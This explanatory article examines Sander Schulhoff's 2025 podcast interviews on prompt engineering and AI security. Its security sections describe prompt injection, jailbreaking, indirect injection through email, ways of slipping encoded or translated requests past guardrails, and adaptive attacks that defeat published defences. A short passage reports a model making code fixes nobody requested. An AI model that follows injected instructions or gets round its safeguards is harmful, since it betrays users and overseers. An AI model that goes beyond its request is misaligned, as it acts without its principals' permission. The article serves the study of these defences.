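# Sander Schulhoff's two 2025 interviews on Lenny's Podcast about prompt engineering and AI security

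## The two interviews and the terms they use

Sander Schulhoff is an AI researcher who founded Learn Prompting, a website that teaches people how to write instructions for AI systems, and HackAPrompt, a competition in which people try to make those systems misbehave. In 2025 he appeared twice on Lenny's Podcast, Lenny Rachitsky's interview show about products and careers. Both interviews are about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply, so whoever writes the prompt has a good deal of control over the reply. The first interview dealt mostly with how to write effective prompts, and the second mostly with attackers who take control of a model's replies.

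*AI prompt engineering in 2025*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, came out on 19 June and runs just under 98 minutes. Schulhoff argued that prompt engineering, which means improving a model's output by changing its input text, still matters, and that a handful of techniques produce most of the improvement. From about the 52nd minute, he discussed attacks on AI systems, a problem he considers unsolvable. Rachitsky aimed the episode at daily chatbot users and at founders and product teams who build on chatbots.

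The second interview, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, followed on 21 December and runs nearly 93 minutes. In it, Schulhoff argued that guardrails do not work. Guardrails are separate models or filters that inspect a main model's inputs and outputs and block what looks malicious. He expects real damage as companies deploy agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email. This time, both men had in mind a listener who was a company's chief information security officer, wondering what to buy.

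### Schulhoff's record and the show's superlatives

In June, Rachitsky introduced Schulhoff as the author of the first prompt engineering guide on the internet, published two months before ChatGPT. Schulhoff gave a more modest account in a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *The Ultimate Guide to Prompting*. He said he had to write a guide for an English class and was already reading about prompting, and the result became Learn Prompting in about October 2022. A few blog posts about prompting existed by then, but he knew of no site that gathered everything in one place. The December episode page credits him with the first "comprehensive" guide, which fits his account better.

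HackAPrompt followed in May 2023. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries worked on ten challenges. Each challenge imitated a real application, such as a translation bot, with a gap for the user's text. Contestants had to fill it so that the model abandoned its task and printed a fixed, harmless phrase, or revealed a hidden key. They could choose GPT-3, ChatGPT or FLAN-T5-XXL. Harder challenges earned more points, shorter prompts scored higher than longer ones, and a success against ChatGPT counted double. Contestants solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji.

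The figure of 600,000 attack prompts combines 560,161 prompts that the organisers logged in the practice area, of which 7.7% worked, and 41,596 formal submissions, of which 83.2% worked. Most of the attempts failed, but the failures are still useful to anyone studying how attackers search. In the June episode, Schulhoff spoke of 600,000 prompt injection "techniques", but the paper lists 29 techniques.

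In June, Schulhoff called HackAPrompt the first AI red teaming competition "to the best of my knowledge". Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. The practice is older than HackAPrompt, whose paper cites researchers who had people attack language models in 2022. Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* makes the narrower claim that it was the first "prompt hacking" competition, and nothing in the paper's survey of earlier work contradicts that. The paper also calls its collection the largest available prompt injection dataset "to date", meaning 2023, when the largest other dataset it discusses held 6,387 prompts. Rachitsky's claim that HackAPrompt is now the biggest red teaming competition would need evidence from contests held after the paper.

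The paper did win Best Theme Paper at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on natural language processing. In both interviews Schulhoff said there were 20,000 submissions, but EMNLP (2023) reports 4,909 full-paper submissions, and a co-author's copy of Schulhoff and colleagues gives the same number. He had told Latent Space that the conference accepted 5,000 of 20,000 submissions, so he may have mistaken the number of submissions for the number of acceptances.

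The show describes his next large project less accurately. According to the June episode page, he wrote the most comprehensive study of prompt engineering ever conducted, with co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Princeton and Stanford, covering over 1,500 papers and more than 200 techniques. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) also calls itself the most comprehensive survey to date. The number of papers is right, as the team narrowed 4,247 records to 1,565, using GPT-4 for part of the sorting. But the survey lists only 58 techniques for text and 40 for images, audio and other media, fewer than half the number the show gave. Google is not among the affiliations, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Princeton and Stanford contributed one author each to a team mostly from the University of Maryland.

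Some of the praise for Schulhoff can't be checked. The December page claims that he has spent more time than anyone alive studying how attackers break AI systems. This looks doubtful, since the University of Maryland's *Computer Science Major Sander Schulhoff's Paper Accepted into EMNLP 2023* (2023) still described him as an undergraduate-level "computer science major", and his own paper cites attacks on language models from 2020. In 2024 Schulhoff said that "a number of" Fortune 500 companies used the HackAPrompt data; by the December episode, the claim had grown to most of them and every leading AI laboratory. He has published no list of users. None of this makes him a poor witness on attacks, since few people have watched so many strangers try to break language models, but his round numbers need checking before anyone repeats them.

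### What he sells

Schulhoff earns money from the subject he warns about. His essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, which covers much the same ground as the December interview, ends with advertisements for a live course on AI red teaming and security, a self-paced version, and a certification exam for those who finish. HackAPrompt also offers companies private red teaming, workshops and security advice. He promoted the course in the December episode too, right after saying that worried companies should invest in education, among other things.

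Schulhoff does not sell guardrails. In June he said that their failure was one of the reasons he had chosen not to build them, and in December he joked that he wanted to scare people into not buying things. He is giving up a share of a market that many start-ups have entered, which is some evidence that he is sincere. But he does sell training and expert assessments, and a security officer who takes his advice and drops a guardrail contract has money left to spend on them. His arguments against guardrails therefore have to be judged by the experiments behind them.

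Two smaller ties went unmentioned in the conversation. When asked in December which security companies were doing good work, Schulhoff named Trustible, which helps firms comply with AI laws, and said he knew its founder. Trustible was also one of HackAPrompt's 13 sponsors in 2023, as were Arthur AI and Preamble, the largest sponsor. *The Prompt Report* lists Arthur AI and Preamble among the makers of tools for detecting malicious prompts. Schulhoff now dismisses such tools, so sponsorship evidently did not win his approval. Rachitsky prints a notice on both episode pages that he may be an investor in the companies discussed.

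### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

In December, Schulhoff explained how people attack language models by asking listeners to imagine he had built a website that turns visitors' ideas into stories. The site sends the model a developer prompt, also known as a system prompt, which contains the builder's standing instructions, in this case to write a story about whatever the user enters. The visitor's text is sent along with it. A malicious visitor might tell the model to drop the story and explain how to build a bomb. If the model complies, that is prompt injection, which Schulhoff defines as getting a model inside an application to ignore its developer's instructions. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the weakness to the design of the models, which cannot reliably tell the developer's instructions from the user's.

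Schulhoff uses "jailbreaking" to mean tricking a model directly, with no developer's application between it and the user. For example, someone might open ChatGPT and get it to say something it should refuse to say.

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks an honest user by planting instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads. Schulhoff's example is an assistant that sorts its owner's inbox, reads a hostile message and forwards private mail to the attacker.

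Schulhoff's historical example of prompt injection was a Twitter bot from September 2022. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran the bot on GPT-3 to reply to people who mentioned remote work. Schulhoff recalled that users got it to produce threats against the president and other hateful speech, and called it the first public example of prompt injection. His outline is right, but the reported details are milder than his version. The Decoder reported that users got the bot to reveal its developer prompt, which contained instructions to respond to tweets with a positive attitude towards remote work, much as he remembered. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022) described the output as embarrassing and ridiculous, and Gizmodo reported that the bot had claimed responsibility for the Challenger shuttle disaster. The programmer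 Simon Willison, who coined the term, preserved the threat: "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work".

The data scientist Riley Goodside had made the weakness public days before the bot case by posting about it on Twitter, which is where the pranksters got the idea. Jon Cefalu of Preamble wrote in a comment on the security blog Schneier on Security (2022) that he had found the problem before it became public, on 3 May 2022, and disclosed it responsibly the same day. Schulhoff credited Preamble with the discovery in his 2024 interview.

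The same page of Willison's site has a duller but more instructive example than the threat. A model instructed to translate a phrase into Spanish printed "LOL" instead, because the phrase contained an instruction to do so. The output was harmless, but this was still prompt injection because the model had stopped doing the job it was given. HackAPrompt could set a harmless phrase as the target for the same reason.

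Schulhoff also gave an example closer to jailbreaking, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 after using ChatGPT in his planning. Schulhoff suggested that the man might have disguised his questions as an experiment, and wondered whether the model was GPT-3, which was years out of date by then. But he said he did not know how the man had gone about it, whether he had needed a jailbreak, or whether the records were public. Las Vegas police had described the man's questions within a week of the explosion, and OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. By these accounts, he probably used no trick, so the bombing is a weak example of jailbreaking and better evidence for the worry that a chatbot can help a dangerous person by answering ordinary questions.

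### Where the distinction blurs

Schulhoff condensed his definitions into a rule of thumb that an attack counts as prompt injection if there is a system prompt and as jailbreaking if there isn't. He immediately added that there were many grey areas. ChatGPT is one of them, because OpenAI gives it a system prompt. Taken literally, the rule would classify his own standard example of jailbreaking, a user tricking ChatGPT into explaining how to build a bomb, as prompt injection, and would limit jailbreaking to models run without a system prompt.

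Schulhoff defines the distinction better in his essay. An attack is prompt injection if a developer has told the model to do a specific task, such as writing stories, and the attacker gets it to do something else. ChatGPT's instructions do not confine it to one task, so an attack on it is still jailbreaking. The drawback is that the classification depends on how specific the developer was. A bot that may only discuss refunds is clearly an application, but a general assistant with a company's name on it and a few rules about tone could be classified either way.

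Willison defines the terms differently. According to his wording, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if it works by joining untrusted user input to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up inside a database command. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself.

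The joining test alone does not settle the ChatGPT case, because ChatGPT combines OpenAI's trusted instructions with the user's untrusted message, just as the story website combines its developer's instructions with a visitor's message. The classification depends on what the attack targets. Getting bomb instructions from ChatGPT is jailbreaking, whatever the system prompt contains, because it defeats the model's safety training. Getting ChatGPT to disregard OpenAI's standing instructions on some harmless matter is prompt injection. A visitor who gets a bomb recipe from the story website has done both, overriding the developer's instruction and the model's training, but Schulhoff's scheme gives the attack a single name. He describes his definitions as aligned with Willison's, and they do agree on the Remoteli.io bot and on a bare model. Willison's version handles the hard cases better because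 it classifies attacks by which defence failed, and an attack can defeat more than one.

Schulhoff used to think of jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (February 2024), he explained that a discussion on X with Willison, Goodside and others had changed his mind. A month later, Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term for the other. They still do, and Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks for language model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. A buyer who reads "prompt injection protection" on a product page therefore cannot tell whether the product is meant to stop a chatbot from being rude, an application from being hijacked, or an email carrying malicious instructions.

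## Whether prompt engineering still matters, and which techniques work

Schulhoff told Rachitsky in June that people declare prompt engineering dead whenever a new model is due, but prompts still matter after it comes out. He had heard the claim the day before at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build products on language models. As he remembered it, another speaker made it right before Schulhoff gave his own talk, titled "Prompt Engineering".

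Schulhoff was defending two different kinds of prompt engineering. Most people do what he calls conversational prompting, such as asking a chatbot for an email and then asking for a more formal version. Developers do the older kind. They write a single prompt for a product, improve it until it works and then leave it alone, running thousands or millions of inputs through it each day. Schulhoff thinks technique matters far more for developers because nobody can read every output, whereas a chatbot user sees a bad answer at once and can ask again.

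His own chatbot habits fit this view. He admitted that he mostly uses no technique, and types requests like "writ emil" or pastes in writing with the words "make better, improve". When a conversation needs more, he thinks examples and background information help most.

### Examples, and the rise from 0% to 90%

If Schulhoff could recommend only one technique, it would be few-shot prompting, which means putting examples of the desired result into the prompt. Someone who wants an email in their own style can paste in a few of their old emails. A developer who wants to sort pizza shop reviews can list some reviews with the correct label after each, then add a new review and leave its label blank for the model to fill in. He advises using a common layout for the examples, such as "Q:" and "A:", because it appears often in training data.

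Schulhoff's main example was a start-up that wanted GPT-4 to do medical coding, turning a doctor's record of a visit into standard codes. His first prompts had little or no accuracy, partly because the codes came out in the wrong format. He then gathered a long list of correctly coded documents, added the reasoning behind each code, and put it all in the prompt. He estimated that accuracy on new transcripts rose by 70%.

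According to the episode page of Lenny's Podcast, a few pairs of examples and labels took medical coding from 0% to 90%. Schulhoff actually used a long list of examples with written reasons, and he never gave 90% as the project's result. He did mention a range of 0% to 90% in June, but as something studies had found about bad and good prompts in general. In 2024 he had told Latent Space that changing the order of the examples could move accuracy from 0% to 90% on some tasks. *The Prompt Report*, which he wrote with colleagues, cites a 2021 paper for this effect but gives the range as below 50% to above 90%. The episode page thus seems to apply a published result about the order of examples to the medical coding project, with the lower figure changed to 0%.

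The remaining evidence is a gain recalled from one unpublished project, and some of that gain came from fixing the format. Better evidence comes from a small benchmark in *The Prompt Report*. Schulhoff and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 2,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and compared six ways of prompting. Prompts that included examples with worked reasoning scored highest. The benchmark covered only one model, now several generations old, but Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current Claude models, also recommends examples. It describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and adds that they improve accuracy.

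This advice no longer holds everywhere. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar writes that showing the newest models examples of how to use a tool limits them to a narrow range of approaches. He now prefers to design the tool so that its options make clear how to use it. Examples are still useful for showing what an answer should look like, but less useful for showing a capable agent how to reach it.

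### Additional information and the professor's email

Schulhoff's second recommendation for everyday use is to tell the model more about the task. He calls this "additional information" because "context" already has too many meanings. For an email, it might be the writer's biography and work history, and for data analysis, a profile of the company. He puts this material at the top of the prompt. The provider can then store the processed text and charge less when a later prompt starts with the same text, and the model is less likely to lose track of the task when the material is long. Anthropic also advises putting long documents at the top.

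Schulhoff showed how much information can matter by describing a project with Philip Resnik, a University of Maryland professor who applies language processing to mental health. They wanted GPT-4 to detect "entrapment" in posts from an online support forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment, the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation, is a warning sign of a crisis. When Schulhoff asked the model what the term meant, its answer did not match the researchers' description, so he pasted that description into the prompt, along with an email in which Resnik had explained the project. Resnik later pointed out that a published paper should not contain their personal information. When Schulhoff took the email out, performance "dropped off a cliff". Changing only the names in the email also hurt performance.

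Schulhoff and colleagues published the whole process as a case study. Two trained coders had labelled 221 posts. Schulhoff received 121 of them to develop his prompt, and the team kept 100 for a final test. He worked for about 20 hours and recorded 47 steps. The team judged each prompt by its F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment, with recall (R), the share of entrapment posts that the model flags:

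F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect classifier scores 1. These are some of the results on the development posts:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment, no examples | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Description and ten labelled examples | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt: ten examples with reasoning, email included twice | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Best prompt, email included once | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
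| Best prompt, names in the email replaced | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt, email removed | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Removing the email lowered the best prompt's F1 score by 0.14. Removing it had earlier halved a weaker prompt's score, from 0.36 to 0.18, so the drop was real. But Schulhoff had accidentally pasted the email in twice, and deleting the second copy lowered the score by 0.08, as did swapping the names. Neither edit removed anything the model needed to know about entrapment, so more than half of the loss could reflect sensitivity to trivial changes. The same prompt's score could also vary by as much as 0.04 between runs. In June, Schulhoff concluded both that information helps and that small edits have large, unpredictable effects, and the scores support the second conclusion at least as well as the first.

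After 20 hours of expert work, about three in five of the posts that the best prompt flagged did not show entrapment. The prompt also mistakenly told the model to flag only people who said explicitly that they felt trapped. Clinical experts found that people often express the feeling indirectly, so this instruction made the model more likely to miss someone at risk, which is the more serious error. Schulhoff and colleagues concluded that prompt engineers need to keep talking to people who understand the problem.

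The team then ran DSPy, a tool that tries out prompts automatically and keeps those that score best. Its best prompt, which someone had slightly edited by hand, reached an F1 of 0.548 on the held-back posts without the email or the mistaken instruction, well above Schulhoff's prompts on the same test. He told Latent Space that DSPy needed ten minutes. The result matters for his defence of prompt engineering because such a tool can also optimise a product prompt that has a set of labelled examples. People still have to choose the examples and decide which mistakes are worst.

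### Splitting, checking and voting

Decomposition means asking the model to list the smaller problems it must solve before it tackles the main one. Schulhoff gave the hypothetical example of a car dealership's chatbot dealing with someone who wants to return a car with a small dent but is unsure of the model and the date they took it. The chatbot has to establish whether this person is a customer, which car they have, when they got it and whether they have insurance. It can look up each point separately, perhaps with help from other agents, and then apply the returns policy.

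Newer models do much of this splitting without being asked. Anthropic now recommends fixed sequences of prompts only when a developer wants to inspect the intermediate results or enforce a particular order. The dealership is one such case, since it would want the database check to happen every time. For ordinary reasoning, telling the model to think thoroughly often works better than writing out a plan for it.

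In self-criticism, the model answers, looks for faults in its answer and then rewrites it. Schulhoff called this a "free performance boost" in some situations and said he repeats it up to three times. But without outside information, a model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 review its answers to grade-school maths problems with no hint about which were wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. *The Prompt Report*, which Schulhoff co-wrote, also cites research in which merely asking "Are you sure?" could change a model's answer.

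Checking works better when the reviewer has criteria to check against. Anthropic recommends having the model verify its work against stated test criteria, especially in coding and maths, though it advises removing such instructions for Claude Opus 5, which already checks itself and may do so excessively. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, separate agents that start afresh and compare the work with its specification tend to do better than self-critique. Anthropic publishes no figures for these recommendations, but they fit the maths result, since a specification gives the reviewer information that a bare request for criticism does not.

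Ensembling, the most advanced of Schulhoff's five techniques, runs the same question through several prompts or models and takes the most common answer. In his example, the question is how many trophies Real Madrid has won. One copy of the model is told to act as an English professor and answers four. A second, told to act as a soccer historian, and a third, with internet access, both answer 13, so the final answer is 13.

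Two of his three voters are roles, and he had told Rachitsky earlier in the conversation that roles do nothing for accuracy. He noticed the tension and said that roles "may or may not work" but might make a model perform differently. That defence is partly fair, because a vote can benefit from voters who make different mistakes, even if none is better on average. But Schulhoff and colleagues describe the "experts" in the method he was illustrating, Mixture of Reasoning Experts, as prompts suited to different kinds of question rather than as job titles. For example, one prompt uses retrieved documents for factual questions, and another has the model write out its reasoning for maths.

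The team's own results for voting were poor. In the MMLU benchmark, asking three times and taking the majority answer helped only the prompts without examples. In the entrapment study, Schulhoff combined the answers from three versions of his best prompt, each with the examples in a different order, and F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.36. Both new orders produced badly structured answers, and he needed another prompt to read them. He told Latent Space that repeated sampling had become less useful as models improved, although he thought ten or more samples might still help.

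Schulhoff left "think step by step", a once-famous instruction, off his list of five techniques. He sees no need for it with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, because they work through a problem before they answer. He kept it for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Over thousands of inputs, he found that GPT-4 failed to write out its reasoning about once in 100 times, which is often enough to matter to someone building a product. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School had reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models that month. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), they found that the instruction gave reasoning models little or no gain in accuracy and made them slower.

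By 2026, a version of the old advice could do harm. Anthropic warns that telling Claude Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer can trigger a refusal, after which an application may switch to an older model.

### Roles, threats and tips

Role prompting means telling a model who it is, for instance "You are a math professor", before giving it a problem. Schulhoff said roles help with writing, where style matters. For questions with a correct answer, he said roles may have helped GPT-3 and early ChatGPT but now do not help "whatsoever".

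Schulhoff recalled a study of about a thousand roles in which those that call for people skills, such as teacher, seemed to do best, although the accuracies were only 0.01 apart. After he argued about it on Twitter, one of the researchers sent him a new analysis that found no predictable effect. He was probably describing the work of Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023). The first version of their paper reported that interpersonal roles helped. In the revised version, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, they tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement from adding a role. On that many questions, chance can easily produce a gap of 0.01.

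Giving a model a role changes what it produces, but not predictably. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, using questions from five datasets, some factual and some about beliefs and values. As a control, they used 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, results varied more between personas than between the rewordings. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance even in the largest models.

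*Playing Pretend* (2025), another Wharton report, comes closer to Schulhoff's view. Across six models and two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, expert roles generally brought no significant gain in accuracy, while roles with little knowledge, such as a small child, often reduced it. The second result seems to conflict with an unpublished test that Schulhoff described to Latent Space. He had told a model either that it was a Harvard-educated maths genius or that it could not do basic addition, and the second prompt did better on a couple of thousand MMLU questions. He gave no scores, so the gap may have been noise. The effect of a role on factual questions is hard to predict, so it is worth testing on the actual task.

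Schulhoff was more tentative about threats and promises, such as telling the model that someone will die if it answers badly or that it will get a $5 tip. He doubted that they worked on modern models but said he had seen no large study. He and his colleagues had previously listed emotional appeals as a technique that may improve benchmark results. Two months after the episode, a Wharton report supported his doubts. It found that neither threats nor tips generally had a significant effect on two benchmarks, although they could improve or worsen performance on individual questions.

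Rachitsky said on air that he always began his requests for episode titles by telling the model it was a world-class copywriter, and that he would now stop. Schulhoff pointed out that writing titles is an expressive task, the kind where he thinks roles do help. Rachitsky agreed that asking for questions in the style of a particular interviewer was useful, but in his summary half an hour later he again promised to give up roles, leaving out the exception for expressive tasks. Lenny's Podcast included that exception in its published takeaways.

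Rachitsky also joked that the claim would go viral again, as it had after a post that said simply that role prompting does not work. In 2024 Schulhoff told Latent Space that the post had drawn feedback "on both sides" and that he had clarified his position in a blog post. In June 2025 he recalled "a ton of hate" in response to it.

### What a prompt could still change in late 2026

A single sentence in a prompt can still make a large difference. On 10 November 2026, Willison quoted Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2, which describes tests on small coding tasks. When the prompt did not specify who owned the code, the model tended to add to the existing code, even if that meant duplicating some of it. Anthropic then added a sentence telling the model that it was the code's owner and long-term maintainer, with control over its design. With that sentence, the model merged duplicated code into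 one shared function in about 75% of runs, up from under 10%.

This has the form of a role prompt. It doesn't contradict Schulhoff's claim about accuracy, because it sets how much freedom the model has and adds no skill. But his category of "expressive" tasks is too narrow to cover it, because a role can also set how far an agent should go, which a programmer may care about much more than tone. One drawback is that a model told it owned the code sometimes made related fixes that nobody had requested.

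Other instructions are no longer needed. Anthropic removed over 80% of the developer prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. Many of the deleted rules were there to prevent mistakes that older models tended to make. Some conflicted with each other or with what users wanted, so a single request might contain instructions both to leave out comments and to document the code. Anthropic replaced one set of rules with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

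These results are compatible. A capable model can work out from a file how to comment the code, but not whether it has permission to redesign the program. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* reports that the quality of the work now depends on how well its author can clear up what the model doesn't know. Additional information has therefore held up best of Schulhoff's five techniques.

His idea that a developer perfects a product's prompt and then leaves it alone has held up less well. OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5, which Willison quoted in April 2026, was to start over with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over old instructions. Anthropic similarly warns that instructions written for earlier models can make Claude Fable 5's output worse. Prompt engineers thus have more work with each new model, as Schulhoff predicted, though much of it is now removing old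 instructions.

Conversational prompts still work when they are badly spelled. In July 2026 Willison reproduced some messages Anthropic researchers had sent to Claude Mythos Preview while it searched for weaknesses in encryption methods. The model worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000, and found mathematical flaws in two of the methods, one a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher. The messages were full of typos and contained little recognisable technique. Mostly, the researchers urged the model not to give up or settle for easy results. One researcher explained that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so "need a good amount of prompting".

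## Why Schulhoff says guardrails fail, and how far the argument holds

A well-written prompt does little to stop people from misusing a product, so many companies buy guardrails. In the December episode of Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff said companies commonly install two. The first blocks malicious messages, such as requests for bomb instructions, before they reach the model, and the second catches harmful answers to attacks the first one missed.

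Schulhoff also described how he thinks vendors sell these products. A large company's security chief hears about prompt injection and calls an AI security firm. The firm runs an automated red teaming tool, usually a language model that writes attacks on other language models, and gets the company's chatbot to produce hate speech or bad advice. This alarms the security chief, and the same firm offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost everything. On air, Schulhoff presented this as how guardrails "get into companies", but in his essay he calls the example "somewhat speculative", and he names no vendor or buyer.

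He considers the demonstration worthless because automated red teaming "works too well". Nearly all of today's chatbots use the same basic design, the transformer, and people can trick every model built on it, so the tool always finds something. Most companies also rent their models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which already know about the weakness. This is a good reason for a security chief not to panic at the results, but a weaker argument against automated testing itself, because a tool that always succeeds can still show which of two systems takes more effort to break. The essay does say that such tools may help if companies use them "in specific ways".

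### What a 99% block rate means

The usual measure of a defence is its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that get through. In Schulhoff's example, one of 100 attacks on a system works, so the attack success rate is 1% and the system is 99% adversarially robust.

Schulhoff argues that vendors can't support such figures because the number of possible attacks is practically unlimited. Any prompt might be an attack, and he puts the number of possible prompts for GPT-5 at one followed by a million zeros. A guardrail that stopped 99% of them would still miss one followed by 999,998 zeros. He concludes that no vendor can test enough prompts for a 99% figure to be statistically significant.

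That conclusion is wrong, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. This is why pollsters need about as many people for a large country as for a city. If a tester picks 1,000 attacks at random and 10 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, however many attacks exist.

The sound objection is that attackers do not choose at random and can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

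1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, an attacker has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. With a filter ten times as good, p falls to 0.1% and the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for the same 95% chance, which a script can send within an hour at one per second. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a bad idea will do worse.

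Schulhoff's criticism of how vendors choose their test attacks is better supported. They usually run a fixed list of old prompts written to fool other models, which makes a guardrail look better than it is. He wants adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker learns from each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including Schulhoff, broke 12 recent defences. Their attack success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, though the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

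Fixed tests can be misleading. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted the standard fixed attack every time, but an adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A vendor could put a useless filter in front of that model, run the fixed attack and report a perfect score.

On air, Schulhoff described the study correctly in outline but got some of its numbers wrong. He said that people broke every defence in perhaps 10 to 30 attempts, while automated attacks needed a couple of orders of magnitude more and succeeded about 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compared the two directly in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, but the quickest needed about 50 attempts. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. Only three people tried all 29, and one of them did better than the software, at 75%, while the other two did worse. When the automated attack worked,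 it typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defence, so the gap in effort was far smaller than he suggested. His account overstates the advantage of human testers, and his company organises human testing.

### Deterrence, intelligence and the best laboratories

Schulhoff also denies that guardrails put attackers off. He said GPT-5 is already fairly hard to trick, so anyone determined enough to attack it will deal with a filter as well. His essay adds that contestants in live events carried on against guardrails "even if it took them a bit longer". But contestants are poor evidence about deterrence. The contest in the October study had a first prize of $8,000, and the organisers did not tell entrants whether a defence was in place, so a defence could hardly have put them off. The extra time may also deter casual attackers.

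In June, he had given a more technical reason, which he called the "intelligence gap". A guardrail is often a smaller model than the one it protects. An attacker can encode a harmful request so that the guardrail fails to decode it and lets it through, while the main model decodes it and complies. Translating the request can work the same way if the guardrail handles only English well.

A more capable guardrail could close that gap, but attacks with no obvious sign of harm are harder to block. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks on agents looked like ordinary office instructions. Whether such a message is malicious depends on who sent it and what the user wanted, so a filter cannot block these attacks without also blocking a lot of legitimate work.

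Schulhoff then asks why a security vendor with few AI researchers would solve a problem that the best AI researchers in the world, at the leading laboratories, have not. This is a fair reply to a vendor who promises to catch every attack, but a weaker one to a vendor who promises only to catch more of them, since a partial defence does not require a full solution. Schulhoff also weakened the argument by saying that laboratories put capabilities ahead of security, because a secure model that is not clever enough to be useful won't sell. Their failure is therefore partly due to how they spend their money.

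Schulhoff sums up the difficulty as "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He said that a programmer who fixes an ordinary software bug can be 99.99% sure that it is gone, while someone who tries to fix a problem in a model can be 99.99% sure that it remains. The percentages are rhetorical, but the difference is real, because developers can train a model to refuse a particular malicious prompt but cannot check every rewording of it. They may still be able to make successful attacks rarer, which would be worth paying for to many buyers.

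Schulhoff ranks instructions in the developer prompt, such as telling the model to ignore malicious requests, below even guardrails as a defence. The October study only partly supports this ranking. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, adaptive attacks beat the two prompt-based defences in 95% and 99% of scenarios, and the four filters in 71% to 94%. With GPT-5 Mini, however, attacks beat one of the prompt-based defences in 47% of scenarios, slightly less often than they beat the best filter. The study credits the other prompt-based defence, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, to a 2024 work by Schulhoff.

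Schulhoff's most serious accusation in the interview is also the hardest to check. He said that people inside guardrail companies had told him, and allowed him to repeat, that their firms were "fabricating statistics" and that some products did not work in languages other than English. The essay makes the milder criticisms of "poor/misleading evaluations" and a heavy reliance on English. Without names, an outsider cannot tell whether he was describing invented numbers, which would be fraud, or bad tests, which may be honest mistakes.

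### What filters can still do

Rachitsky asked Schulhoff whether even imperfect guardrails are worth using if they make an attack 10%, 50% or 90% harder. Schulhoff mostly argued against installing every guardrail product at once, which would leave a team little time for its own product. He said only that he would not deploy just one guardrail either, because it seemed to add no defence.

The study he co-wrote is more favorable to detectors, which Nasr and colleagues call "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy" because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. That matters for a public website, where a filter might stop many people who paste in an old trick and give up when it fails. Careful attackers matter more for a system that holds valuable data, and a filter offers little protection against them.

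Filters can also block legitimate work, a drawback Schulhoff hardly mentioned. Without a filter, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, it completed only 39%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. With PromptGuard, it completed 72%, but attacks succeeded 94% of the time. A buyer should therefore ask how much legitimate work a filter blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

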